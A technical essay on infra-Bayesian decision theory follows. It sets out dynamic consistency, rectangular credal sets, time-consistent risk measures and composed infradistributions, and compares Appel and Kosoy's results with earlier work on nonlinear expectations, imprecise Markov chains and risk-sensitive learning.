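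Many economists accept *consequentialism*, the principle that only payoffs that are still possible should affect a choice. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, build this principle into their update rule and evaluate uncertain payoffs by working backwards. A drawback is that their agents may care when they receive information, even if they cannot act on it.

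A thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* tests this principle. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying now costs $100 and brings you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing.

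Appel uses this case to motivate an off-history utility other than zero. But the agent still refuses if g is the same for both policies, because there is only one probability distribution here and g cancels out. The payoff after heads depends on the policy, so infra-Bayesians let the belief depend on the policy too. After tails, each policy's belief has half of the original probability, plus a constant of 5,000 for paying or 0 for refusing. The agent then pays, as long as it compares the policies' values before normalising, because normalising each belief separately would delete the constants.

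Appel worked through a related case in which the scale factor, rather than the constant, determines the choice. A driver finds you dying in a desert and will take you to the city only if the driver predicts that you will pay on arrival. The prediction is right 99% of the time. Utility is 0 for dying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. Once you are in the city, refusing looks better by 0.1. But the policy of paying leaves a measure of 0.99 on survival and is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, while the policy of refusing leaves only 0.01 and is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Dying has utility 0 and so adds nothing to either constant, but the agent pays because the two scale factors differ so much.

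A reader of Appel and Kosoy's posts asked why the earlier person should be the one who is right, if the person before the toss cares about both branches and the person after it doesn't. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's prior. Dynamic consistency describes what happens if the earlier self can make later selves act on its judgement. The designer of a learning algorithm has that power. The usual guarantees for such algorithms measure performance under the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should keep evaluating its actions by that prior.

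Kosoy allowed for an exception when an earlier self has good reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the later self has finished a long computation. The agent's beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways that no update on an observation of that world would produce. The standard rule applies again if we treat the result of the computation as an observation too.

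## Consistency over time: recursive penalties and composed infradistributions

An agent that remembers its off-history utility can keep to its plans whatever it believes. It can also keep to them after forgetting the branches that did not happen, provided that its beliefs are structured from the start so that today's value of a payoff equals today's value of tomorrow's value. Much of the dynamic theory in economics and finance requires this condition, and Appel's rule for composing infradistributions produces beliefs that satisfy it.

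### Tomorrow's value as a payoff

Suppose the agent learns tomorrow which event G in some partition has occurred, and learns the exact state later. Let h₀(f) be today's value of f and h₁(f) tomorrow's value. Tomorrow's value is one number for each event G, so it is itself a payoff function, and the agent can value it today. *Time consistency* requires

h₀(f) = h₀(h₁(f)) for every f.

In finance, −h₁ is called a *conditional risk measure*. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2010) uses the usual axioms for convex risk measures, except that any amount the bank will know tomorrow counts as a constant. So if k depends only on G, then h₁(f + k) = h₁(f) + k.

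This property already implies that tomorrow's value depends only on payoffs that are still possible. Suppose f and f′ agree on G and differ by at most d elsewhere. Let k be 0 on G and d elsewhere. Then f′ lies between f − k and f + k, so h₁(f′) lies between h₁(f) − k and h₁(f) + k. Since k is 0 on G, h₁(f′) = h₁(f) there.

*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) lists several equivalent forms of time consistency. Under one of them, if f will be worth at least as much as f′ tomorrow whatever happens, then f is worth at least as much as f′ today. So if the agent changes what a plan does in some event to something they will prefer at that point, the plan's value today never falls.

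The earlier credal set with the priors (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on states a, b and c fails the condition. A bet that pays 1 in state b is worth 0.20 today. If the agent learns tomorrow whether the state is c, the bet will then be worth 0.25 if the state is not c and 0 if it is. But a bet that pays those amounts tomorrow is worth only 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 today. The two values differ because the second prior makes "not c" unlikely and the first makes b unlikely given "not c", but no prior in the set does both.

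We can repair the set by adding (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which combine each prior's probability for "not c" with the other's conditional probabilities. The bet on b is now worth 0.10 today, as the recursion requires. The other bet, which pays 1.2 in state a, is still worth 0.12. So the agent now plans to bet on a and will still want to after the news, but it no longer prefers the bet on b, as it originally did.

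Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider named this property of the repaired set *rectangularity* in 2003. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for tomorrow's events with other members' conditional probabilities given those events.

### How penalties add up

With penalties, tomorrow's value in event G is the minimum of E_r[f] + c_G(r) over conditional distributions r on G. Today's value of a payoff that depends only on G uses a penalty γ on the probabilities of tomorrow's events. If we put one minimum inside the other, we choose probabilities for the events and a conditional distribution within each event. Together these make up one distribution p over states, and its total penalty is

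c(p) = γ(p) + Σ p(G) c_G(p_G),

where γ(p) depends only on the probabilities p gives to tomorrow's events, p_G is p conditioned on G, and the sum runs over these events.

Hans Föllmer and Irina Penner studied this condition in 2006. In this condition, the penalty to the end equals the penalty to an intermediate date plus the remaining penalty expected under p itself. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) calls it the co-cycle property and credits Föllmer and Penner with relating the recursion to Bellman's principle of optimality. Acciaio and Penner prove that, for risk measures that are continuous from above, the condition on minimal penalties is equivalent to time consistency over any number of dates.

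The proof uses acceptance sets. Under a time-consistent rule, a position is acceptable today exactly when it is the sum of a position that is acceptable today and whose value the bank will know tomorrow, and a position that will be acceptable tomorrow whatever happens. The minimal penalty on p is the largest expected loss under p among acceptable positions, so it equals the largest expected loss among positions of the first kind plus the largest among positions of the second kind.

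The economists Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005) derived the same formula from preferences in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*. They interpret the minimum as the choice of a malevolent opponent, Nature, who incurs the penalty. Nature can choose p today and incur the penalty c(p). Alternatively, it can choose the distribution with the smallest penalty among those that give tomorrow's events the same probabilities as p, wait until an event G occurs, and then incur c_G(p_G) to switch to p_G, p's conditional distribution given G. The *no-gain condition* says that both methods have the same expected total penalty. Because payoffs arrive at several dates in their setting, they multiply tomorrow's penalty by a discount factor β.

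If someone has variational preferences at every date, ignores unrealised branches, has unbounded utility and treats no state as irrelevant, they are dynamically consistent exactly when the no-gain condition holds. If every penalty is zero or infinite, the total is zero only when each penalty in the sum is zero. The credal set is then rectangular, meaning that p belongs to it exactly when the parts of p belong to their own credal sets.

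Maccheroni and colleagues show that the condition still lets us pick any one-step penalty at each point in the tree of possible observations and add these penalties up backwards from the end. Updating then means moving to the next part of the tree. The earlier rule, which conditions each distribution and divides its penalty by the probability of the observation, gives the same result, c_G.

Similar restrictions apply to other theories of ambiguity, such as the smooth ambiguity model, in which a person averages a concave function of expected utility over a range of probability distributions. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023) find that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together require a condition resembling rectangularity.

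### Relative entropy passes and the Gini index fails

Relative entropy satisfies the condition because logarithms turn products into sums. The ratio p(s)/q(s) is the ratio of the probabilities of G times the ratio of the conditional probabilities of s, so

R(p‖q) = R(p‖q on tomorrow's events) + Σ p(G) R(p_G‖q_G).

Suppose someone with θ = 1 and two fair coins as a reference will receive 1 if both land heads and nothing otherwise. We can calculate today's value directly:

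−ln(¼e⁻¹ + ¾) ≈ 0.172.

The bet is worth 0.380 after a first head and nothing after a first tail. Today's value of that payoff is −ln(½e^(−0.380) + ½), which is again 0.172.

The penalties also add up to the relative entropy of the whole distribution. The minimising distribution gives the first toss a 0.406 chance of heads, at a penalty of 0.0177. It gives the second toss a 0.269 chance of heads after a first head, at a penalty of 0.1109, and leaves it fair after a first tail. Weighting the second penalty by the chance of a first head gives a total of 0.0177 + 0.406 × 0.1109 ≈ 0.0628. The chance of 0.269 also minimises the value tomorrow, so Nature's original choice remains optimal.

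With discounting, θ has to grow by a factor of 1/β each period for the recursion to hold.

Now replace relative entropy with the Gini index, with λ = 1. The values are those of mean-variance preferences.

| Penalty | Today's value | Value after a first head | Today's value of tomorrow's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.172 | 0.380 | 0.172 |
| Gini index | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.170 |

This mismatch can lead a person to abandon a plan. Suppose that after a first head the person may take a sure 0.36 instead of tossing the second coin. Today, a plan to take the sure amount is worth 0.18 − 0.0162 ≈ 0.164, more than the 0.156 for tossing. But after a first head, tossing is worth 0.375, more than the sure 0.36, so the person tosses.

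The Gini index also splits into a part for tomorrow's events and a remainder, but it weights the remaining penalty in each event G by p(G)²/q(G) instead of p(G). If Nature lowers the chance of a first head from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight after a head is 0.32 instead of the 0.4 required by the recursion. Distorting the second toss after a head therefore adds too little penalty today, which lowers today's value. Using the Gini index separately for each toss and adding the penalties restores consistency, but the total penalty is no longer a Gini index.

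### When only the distribution matters

Average Value at Risk is also inconsistent over time. At the 20% level, a position that loses 10 with probability 0.1 needs capital of 5. Suppose the bank will receive a warning with probability 0.2, and the loss occurs only after a warning, with probability one half. After a warning, all of the worst fifth of outcomes lose 10, so the requirement rises to 10. Applying the same measure today to a requirement of 10 with probability 0.2 gives 10, while applying it directly to the position gives 5.

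A regulator may accept a weaker condition than full consistency. Acciaio and Penner think *rejection consistency*, or prudence, is particularly suitable because it keeps the regulator on the safe side when information arrives. It requires today's capital requirement to be at least the amount needed today to cover tomorrow's requirement. In this example, today's requirement is 5 and the amount needed to cover tomorrow's is 10, so Average Value at Risk fails this test too.

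The entropic measure has no such trouble. With γ = 0.1, the requirement is 6.20 after a warning and 1.59 today, and 1.59 is also the result of applying the measure in two steps. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that essentially no other law-invariant measure passes. Their theorem assumes that

- today's capital requirement depends only on the distribution of the final payoff under a reference probability P;
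- the measure is time-consistent;
- it is *relevant*, so any position that may lose money and never gains any needs positive capital;
- new continuous randomness arrives in every period.

The measure must then be entropic, with the same parameter γ at every date. If it is convex, γ lies in [0, ∞]. It is coherent only at γ = 0, where it equals the expected loss under P, and at γ = ∞, where it equals the essential supremum of the loss under P.

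Kupper and Schachermayer worked with infinitely many periods. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two are enough, without assuming convexity or continuity.

Strzalecki's argument about multiplier preferences shows roughly why. Time consistency lets us replace tomorrow's lottery with its value, and under law invariance only the overall distribution of payoffs matters. Together they give an independence property for mixtures of lotteries, so apart from limiting cases, the ranking is by E_P[v(X)]. Constant additivity then restricts v to linear and exponential functions.

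Beiglböck and colleagues trace the rigidity to the first assumption, which does not account for when the bank learns the outcome. They replace it with *adapted law invariance*, which requires equal capital for two positions only when they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way. Many more measures then qualify. At each date, one can apply any relevant law-invariant measure with the Fatou property to the distribution of the next date's requirement. Average Value at Risk applied this way requires 10 when the bank will receive a warning and 5 when the loss comes without one.

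The theorem does not apply to penalties that depend on more than distributions under P. A credal set for an urn of unknown composition need not be law-invariant under any P, so it can be rectangular without being entropic.

### Composing infradistributions

Appel composes beliefs with a *kernel* K, which assigns to each first-stage outcome x an infradistribution K(x) over a second-stage outcome y. The kernel must also vary continuously with x and satisfy shared Lipschitz and compactness conditions. The *semidirect product* of a first-stage belief h and a kernel K gives a payoff f(x, y) the value

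(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

Here x ↦ … is the function that maps each x to the value that K(x) assigns to the remaining payoff. This is the time-consistency recursion, where h is today's functional and K(x) is tomorrow's.

The a-measures show the match with penalties. Murphy picks an a-measure (m, b) from the set for h and, for each x, an a-measure (m_x, b_x) from the set for K(x). With finitely many outcomes, the composed measure gives the pair (x, y) the weight m(x)m_x(y), and its constant is

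b + Σ m(x) b_x.

If all the beliefs are constant-additive, m is a probability distribution and this is Föllmer and Penner's formula. If they are all crisp, every constant is zero and the composed set is rectangular.

Composition does not change the first-stage belief if every K(x) assigns the value c to every sure payoff c. When all bounded payoffs are available, this condition requires every K(x), but not h, to be constant-additive.

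Suppose x is the toss of a fair coin, and after heads the kernel has the a-measures (μ, 0) and (0.9μ, 0.1), so a sure payoff of 2 is worth 1.9. After tails the kernel is an ordinary distribution. A bet that pays 2 on heads is worth 0.95, and one that pays 2 on tails is worth 1. The agent prefers to bet on tails, although the coin is fair under h and neither bet depends on the second stage.

### Infinitely many stages

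A learning agent needs beliefs about infinite sequences of observations. Appel builds these by composing one kernel after another. To value a payoff that depends on the whole sequence, we assume the worst about everything after stage n, within fixed compact sets, and evaluate the resulting payoff with the belief about the first n stages. The payoff's value is the limit of these evaluations as n grows. Appel proved that if every kernel is constant-additive, this limit exists, does not depend on the compact sets, and agrees with the n-stage belief on payoffs that depend only on the first n stages.

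The proof requires that adding later stages not change the value of a payoff that depends only on early stages. Constant-additive kernels guarantee this because the payoff is constant at each later stage, and these kernels leave constants unchanged. If every later stage used the kernel that values a sure 2 at 1.9, a payoff of 2 settled at the first stage would fall to 1.9, then 1.81, and eventually towards 1. With the a-measures (μ, 0) and (2μ, 0), a settled payoff of −1 would become −2, −4, −8 and so on, with no finite limit.

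Constant additivity is sufficient, but Appel did not know whether it was necessary. A later version of the theorem mainly requires that each kernel have λ ≤ 1 and assign a certain payoff of c a value of at least c. For infradistributions defined on all bounded payoffs, these conditions are still equivalent to constant additivity. If payoffs are restricted to between 0 and 1, the conditions also allow cohomogeneous kernels, which result from updating credal sets with an off-history utility of 1.

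### Conditioning undoes constant additivity

Infra-Bayesian updating usually destroys the property that composition needs. Take the repaired set from the three-state example, suppose c would have paid 1/2, and let the agent learn that the state is not c. If a payoff has worst-case conditional expectation v, its updated value is

min(4v/3, 2v/3 + 1/3).

A sure payoff of 1/2 is now worth 2/3. If we used this belief as a kernel, it would change the first-stage belief even about payoffs between 0 and 1.

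The update preserves the agent's choices. The bets on a and b have v = 0.30 and v = 0.25, so their updated values are 0.40 and 0.33. The formula increases with v, and other payoffs in c give other increasing formulas, at least for v up to 1. So when a belief has this composed form and the agent observes the first-stage outcome, the off-history utility affects the updated values but not the ranking of payoffs up to 1.

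Appel also proved that any update of a composed belief is again a composition of two beliefs. We update each K(x) on its own part of the observation, which subtracts a constant and divides by a factor. In the new first-stage belief, we multiply the payoff at x by that factor and then add the constant back. This keeps the combined values correct, but the first-stage belief is generally no longer the projection of the whole belief to the first stage.

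### The cost of each route

Rectangularity can force an agent to consider probabilities it knows to be wrong. In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black and between 30 and 50 are red. If the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 70/120 to 90/120, and the conditional probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. A rectangular set must include every combination of these, so in some of its distributions the probability of black is as low as 31/120 or as high as 51/120. The Ellsberg pattern also disappears, because the agent now prefers black to red whether or not yellow also wins.

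The result also depends on the order in which the agent expects to learn things. Suppose each of two coins has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1/2 if the first coin lands tails, 1 if both land heads, and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth 0.44 if we compose the beliefs starting with the first coin, and 0.40 if we start with the second, because Murphy's later choice can respond to the earlier outcome. A belief designed for one order need not be time-consistent for the other.

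The off-history route avoids these restrictions, but the agent must remember what it would have received in histories that did not occur and let this affect its choices. Averaging over hypotheses makes this dependence hard to avoid, even if each hypothesis is rectangular. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the repaired credal set and to the single distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and compares a bet paying 1.3 in state a with one paying 1 in state b.

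| Payoff in state c | Bet on a | Bet on b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.600 |

These are the values before any observation, and the better bet depends on what c pays. To keep to its plan after learning that the state is not c, the agent must still take c's payoff into account. The averaged belief is therefore not rectangular, although both hypotheses are.

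## Which infra-Bayesian results were already known

In 2020, Appel and Kosoy called the first three theorems of infra-Bayesian theory fairly elementary and thought that someone had probably proved them in greater generality in convex analysis. One of the three states that two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to at least one payoff. They described what came after those theorems as more novel. They also mentioned imprecise probability and Shige Peng's book on nonlinear expectations, which they had found only after developing their own version. The main innovations they listed were the extra data attached to probabilities, which allow a dynamically consistent update, and the link to reinforcement learning.

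Kosoy later traced the update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. The duality theorem, the rules for combining beliefs and the results on sequences come after the first three theorems, so by the 2020 account they belong to the more novel part, but most of them also have earlier counterparts.

### Nonlinear expectations

*Kolmogorov type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations* (Denk, Kupper and Nendel, 2015) states Peng's definition, which dates from the mid-2000s. The definition requires only that a nonlinear expectation E be monotone and map every constant to itself. This literature usually takes the highest expectation over a set of probabilities instead of the lowest, so E is convex, and h(f) = −E(−f) is the matching concave functional.

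Appel identified Peng's functionals with crisp infradistributions. This is right for *sublinear* expectations, which are convex and scale with the payoff, but Peng's definition also covers convex expectations that do not scale. Denk and colleagues prove that every convex expectation is constant-additive, so with its sign reversed, it attaches a penalty to each probability distribution. Therefore, on bounded continuous payoffs, every constant-additive infradistribution is one of Peng's nonlinear expectations with its sign reversed.

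Appel also wrote that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to have gone beyond the crisp case, but Renato Pelessoni and Paolo Vicig had introduced convex previsions, which carry penalties, in 2003. Nendel (2018) notes in *Markov chains under nonlinear expectation* that convex previsions, convex expectations and convex risk measures correspond one to one. All three have λ = 1, however, so they do not include most of the beliefs that infra-Bayesian updating produces.

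Other counterparts come from more distant fields. Damir Filipović and Michael Kupper studied hulls of risk measures in 2007. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008) is about long-run beliefs. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid connected maximum entropy with worst-case loss in 2004.

| Infra-Bayesian result | Earlier counterpart | Year | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality: h as a minimum over a-measures | *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* | 2015 | Exact for the formula, partial for the description of the sets |
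| h(c) = c for all constants implies constant additivity | Denk and colleagues | 2015 | Exact |
| Infimum of two beliefs | Föllmer and Schied | 2002 | Exact if constant-additive |
| Mixture of beliefs | Kusuoka | 2001 | Partial |
| Supremum as a concave monotone hull | Filipović and Kupper | 2007 | Exact if constant-additive |
| Pullback of a belief along a map | Denk and colleagues | 2015 | Exact if constant-additive |
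| Infinite composition | Denk and colleagues | 2015 | Exact if constant-additive |
| Unique stationary crisp belief | *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* | 2008 | Partial: finitely many states |
| Updating a composed belief gives a composed belief | None found | | |
| Entropy of a crisp belief | Grünwald and Dawid | 2004 | Exact |
| Entropy with scale factors | None found | | |

The infimum of several infradistributions, with its sign reversed, is the capital requirement of a bank that must satisfy several supervisors. Kusuoka's representation uses averages much as an infra-Bayesian prior does, but it covers only law-invariant risk measures.

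### The duality theorem

In *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, Patrick Cheridito, Michael Kupper and Ludovic Tangpi do not assume constant additivity, so their measures can have any finite total weight, as a-measures can. The table lists their basic result, with its sign reversed, next to Appel's theorem for all bounded continuous payoffs.

| | Appel and Kosoy | Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi |
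|---|---|---|
| States | A Polish space | Any non-empty set |
| Payoffs | Bounded and continuous | A linear space of functions that also contains the minimum of any two members, and of any member and 1 |
| Shape of h | Monotone, concave, finite, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 | Monotone and concave; may be −∞ |
| Continuity | Lipschitz, with compact almost-support | If payoffs rise to f, their values rise to h(f) |
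| Conclusion | One-to-one match with certain sets of a-measures | h(f) = min (m(f) + b(m)) over countably additive measures m, for f inside the region where h is finite |

Appel's hypotheses imply the others, and only continuity needs an argument. Suppose that continuous payoffs f₁, f₂, … increase pointwise to a continuous payoff f, and let D be the largest difference between f and f₁. Given ε > 0, let C be the compact set given by compact almost-support. The convergence is uniform on C by Dini's lemma, so for any δ > 0, fₙ is within δ of f on C for all large enough n.

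Let k be the larger of fₙ and f − δ in each state. On C, k equals fₙ, so by the choice of C, h(k) and h(fₙ) differ by at most εD. Everywhere, k is within δ of f, so by the Lipschitz condition h(k) and h(f) differ by at most Lδ. So h(fₙ) is within εD + Lδ of h(f), and we can make both terms as small as we like.

The converse fails. With a single state, the function

h(x) = (1 − e^(−x)) / (1 − e^(−1))

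meets the continuity condition, but it gets steeper without limit as x falls, so it is not Lipschitz. The multiplier preference with a normal reference distribution is Lipschitz but lacks compact almost-support. The 2015 result represents both, although neither is an infradistribution.

Its proof extends a classical theorem about linear functionals. The plane touching h at f inherits the continuity condition from h, so its slopes form a countably additive measure by the Daniell–Stone theorem.

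Appel's theorem also characterizes the sets of a-measures that occur, and proving this extra part takes only a few lines. Let (m, b) be in the set, and let k be a continuous payoff between 0 and 1 that is zero on C. For any t > 0, compact almost-support gives h(−tk) ≥ −εt. Since m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f, we get −t·m(k) + b ≥ −εt, or m(k) ≤ ε + b/t. Letting t grow shows that every measure in the set puts at most ε of its mass outside C, however large its constant b. The same argument with k = 1 and the Lipschitz condition bounds the total mass by L. The usual separation argument shows that different sets give different functionals.

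The original version, with payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact space, takes slightly more work. We can extend h to payoffs above 1 by giving each one the highest value h takes on any permitted payoff below it. But h is −∞ when a payoff is negative somewhere, so the 2015 formula applies only to payoffs that stay above some positive number. We extend the formula to the remaining payoffs by taking limits, and the minimum may then become an infimum. For instance, with one state and h(x) = √x, the tangent lines have constants that approach 0 as their slopes grow, but no line touches the curve at x = 0, so the infimum there is not attained.

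Both theorems use continuous payoffs because requiring the matching continuity property on all bounded measurable payoffs would rule out complete ignorance about a number between 0 and 1. Denk and colleagues show that for any convex expectation with that stronger property, there is a single probability such that changing a payoff on an event of probability zero never changes its value. Under complete ignorance, changing the payoff at any one point can change the value, so every point would need positive probability, which is impossible for uncountably many points.

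Earlier work on constant-additive functionals includes Föllmer and Schied's textbook and Volker Krätschmer's 2005 paper on when convex risk measures can be represented by probabilities. So the central formula of the 2020 duality theorem was already known. The theorem adds the exact class of sets, which can be derived by standard methods.

### Hulls and extensions

The intersection of two beliefs' sets corresponds to the smallest concave, monotone functional that lies on or above both h₁ and h₂. Its value at f is the supremum of

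p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂)

over all weights p and payoffs f₁ and f₂ whose mixture p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂ never exceeds f.

Suppose there are three states, a, b and c, and one belief is that P(a) is at least 0.4 while the other is that P(b) is at least 0.4. Under either belief alone, a bet that pays 1 on "a or b" is worth 0.4. This bet is an even mixture of a bet that pays 2 on a and a bet that pays 2 on b. The bet on a is worth 0.8 under the first belief, and the bet on b is worth 0.8 under the second, so the combined value is 0.8. The intersection of the two beliefs gives the same value, since P(a) + P(b) must then be at least 0.8.

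Filipović and Kupper had already constructed, for any function, the largest closed convex, monotone and cash-additive function below it. When the two beliefs are constant-additive, Appel's supremum is this construction with the sign reversed. Appel applies the technique to a wider class of beliefs.

A *pullback* extends a belief about part of the world to the least informative belief about the whole that agrees with it. Its value for a payoff f is the highest value that the original belief gives to any payoff that depends only on the known part and never exceeds f. If an agent knows only that the first of two coins is fair, a bet on "at least one head" is worth 0.5, because it pays at least as much as a bet on heads for the first coin. A bet on two heads is worth 0. With the sign reversed, this is the *maximal extension* of Denk and colleagues, who relate it to work on extending niveloids.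 Appel adds a condition on the map between the two spaces so that the pullback still has compact almost-support.

The maximal extension is too cautious for infinite sequences. Suppose someone is certain that a sequence of coin tosses will be exactly y, but we know only how they value payoffs that depend on finitely many tosses. A payoff of 1 if the sequence is y and 0 otherwise should be worth 1 to them. But no finite number of tosses can distinguish y from every other sequence, so the best payoff of the known kind that never exceeds this one is 0, and the extension therefore values it at 0.

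Denk and colleagues solve this with a nonlinear version of Kolmogorov's extension theorem. They start from beliefs about every finite set of stages and require them to be *consistent*, meaning that adding stages does not change the value of a payoff that does not depend on them. If these beliefs are convex expectations and continuous from above, exactly one extension to all bounded measurable payoffs has the right continuity properties. They then build consistent families of beliefs from kernels.

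Appel's infinite composition of constant-additive kernels satisfies the conditions of this theorem. The finite beliefs are consistent by composition and continuous by the argument with Dini's lemma. The two constructions agree on continuous payoffs because, in both, the payoffs that depend on finitely many stages determine every penalty. The 2015 theorem is earlier and covers more payoffs. No counterpart has been found for Appel's later version, which allows some kernels with λ < 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

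### Stationary beliefs

An ordinary Markov chain often settles into a stationary distribution, which one more step leaves unchanged. Appel proved a similar result for chains whose steps are crisp kernels. The result uses a metric under which no two states are more than 1 apart, and defines the distance between two credal sets as the farthest that any member of either set can be from the other set. If one step always multiplies this distance by at most some fixed c < 1, there is exactly one stationary credal set, and repeated steps from any crisp belief converge to it.

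Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.1 and 0.3 after a dry day and between 0.5 and 0.7 after a wet one. The two sets are 0.4 apart, so c = 0.4. Someone who starts with no idea about the weather has these beliefs about later days:

| Days ahead | Lowest chance of rain | Highest chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.532 |
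| Limit | 0.167 | 0.500 |

The limits solve l = 0.1 + 0.4l and u = 0.3 + 0.4u.

For finitely many states, *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* had already established a unique invariant upper expectation, the highest expectation over a stationary credal set. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) gives the result under the easily checked condition that, for some n, the upper probability of going from every state to every state, including itself, in exactly n steps is positive. *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) uses this kind of condition to prove theorems about long-run averages.

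Any chain that meets this condition also meets Appel's, once we treat n steps as one. The credal set after n steps from any starting state is convex, so it contains a distribution that gives every state a positive probability. That distribution overlaps with every distribution reachable from another starting state, which keeps the distance between the sets below 1. Appel's condition also covers some chains that fail this one, such as a chain with a state that it eventually enters and never leaves.

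Appel's theorem covers a wider range of state spaces than earlier results, since it holds on every Polish space. Its proof uses a familiar method, Banach's fixed-point theorem. Feng and Zhao had already gone beyond finitely many states in *Ergodicity on Sublinear Expectation Spaces* (2017), where they found an invariant expectation for Peng's G-Brownian motion, a random motion with uncertain volatility, on a circle. More recently, *Weighted Harris--oscillation contraction and invariant expectations for nonlinear Markov semigroups* (2026) obtains unique invariant sublinear expectations for certain continuous-time processes in several dimensions and shows that they are ergodic.

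None of these stationarity results uses penalties, and neither does Appel's. Nendel does allow them, for chains in continuous time with finitely many states. At every moment, nature chooses the rates q at which the chain jumps between states and incurs a penalty c(q). With the signs used here, the value v(t) of a payoff due after time t solves

v′(t) = inf over q of (q·v(t) + c(q)),

with one such equation for each starting state. Nendel proves that every suitable choice of rates and penalties produces a chain of this kind, and uses the equation to calculate bounds on option prices.

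### Disintegration and entropy

The classical disintegration theorem splits any joint distribution of x and y into a distribution of x and a conditional distribution of y for each x. Appel could not do this for every infradistribution. The infra-Bayesian theorem on updating composed beliefs covers only infradistributions that already have this two-part form. With it, an agent that has a credal set of priors over its hypotheses can update both the priors and the hypotheses. I have found no earlier counterpart to this theorem.

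For a crisp belief over finitely many states, Appel's definition gives the largest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the credal set. This equals the shortest expected message length a code can guarantee when Murphy picks the distribution. If P(red) lies between 0.6 and 0.9, both numbers are about 0.971 bits per draw. A code designed for P(red) = 0.6 averages about 0.971 bits if the true probability is 0.6, and about 0.795 bits if it is 0.9. Grünwald and Dawid proved that maximising entropy and minimising worst-case loss are dual problems, and they credited Flemming Topsøe with the Shannon entropy case, from more than twenty years earlier.

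For other infradistributions, Appel defines entropy as the largest value of λ times the entropy of μ over the minimal points with λ + b = 1. This makes sense for cohomogeneous beliefs, which have no other minimal points, but it ignores most of the information in a penalty. In a multiplier preference, only the reference probability meets the condition, with λ = 1 and b = 0. The preference therefore has the same entropy as the reference probability for every θ, however little the person trusts that probability.

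## Learning under a convex risk measure or a variational preference

Kosoy and Appel minimise over many probabilities because their agent cannot identify one true distribution. Most research on learning with risk measures starts from an easier problem, in which each action has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards that the learner can estimate as precisely as it likes by repeating the action. The learner knows the risk measure and looks for the action whose distribution has the highest value under it. More data reduces its ignorance of the distributions but does not make it less risk-averse. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this ignorance epistemic uncertainty and the randomness that remains in the rewards aleatoric uncertainty.

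Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, give the example of testing new drugs on similar patients. The drug with the best average result may also kill some patients. Someone who judges drugs by the patients who do worst could prefer a different drug.

### Where to apply the risk measure

A learner who acts many times can apply a risk measure to each reward separately, to the total reward, or recursively to today's reward together with tomorrow's value. The choice can matter a great deal, even if rewards are independent.

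Suppose an action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Average Value at Risk at the 20% level values one reward at 0, because the worst fifth of outcomes all pay nothing. But its value for the mean of n rewards approaches the expectation, 1/2. Let X̄ be the mean reward, μ its expectation and σ the standard deviation of a single reward. At level λ, every distribution Q in the credal set multiplies the probability of an event by at most 1/λ, so

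μ − E_Q[X̄] ≤ E_P|X̄ − μ|/λ ≤ σ/(λ√n),

which shrinks to zero as n grows. In the example, the value is about 0.43 for 100 rewards and 0.493 for 10,000. A learner offered a sure 0.45 per round instead would accept it for 100 rounds but not for 1,000.

The entropic measure, by contrast, is additive for independent payoffs, so n rewards together are worth n times as much as one. For γ = 1, the action is worth 0.380 per round, however many rounds there are.

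The penalties explain the difference. Under the entropic measure, the worst-case distribution lowers the chance of a reward from 0.5 to 0.269 in every round, with a penalty of 0.111 per round in relative entropy. The loss in expected reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to the number of rounds n, so this remains the worst case. Under Average Value at Risk at 20%, an allowed distribution over the whole sequence has a relative entropy of at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61. This is enough to lower the chance of a reward to 0.269 in about 14 rounds, which hardly affects the mean over thousands of rounds.

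| Risk measure applied to | Average Value at Risk, 20% | Entropic measure, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward | 0 | 0.380 |
| The total of 100 rewards, per round | 0.43 | 0.380 |
| The mean of 100 rewards | 0.43 | 0.499 |
| 100 rewards recursively, per round | 0 | 0.380 |

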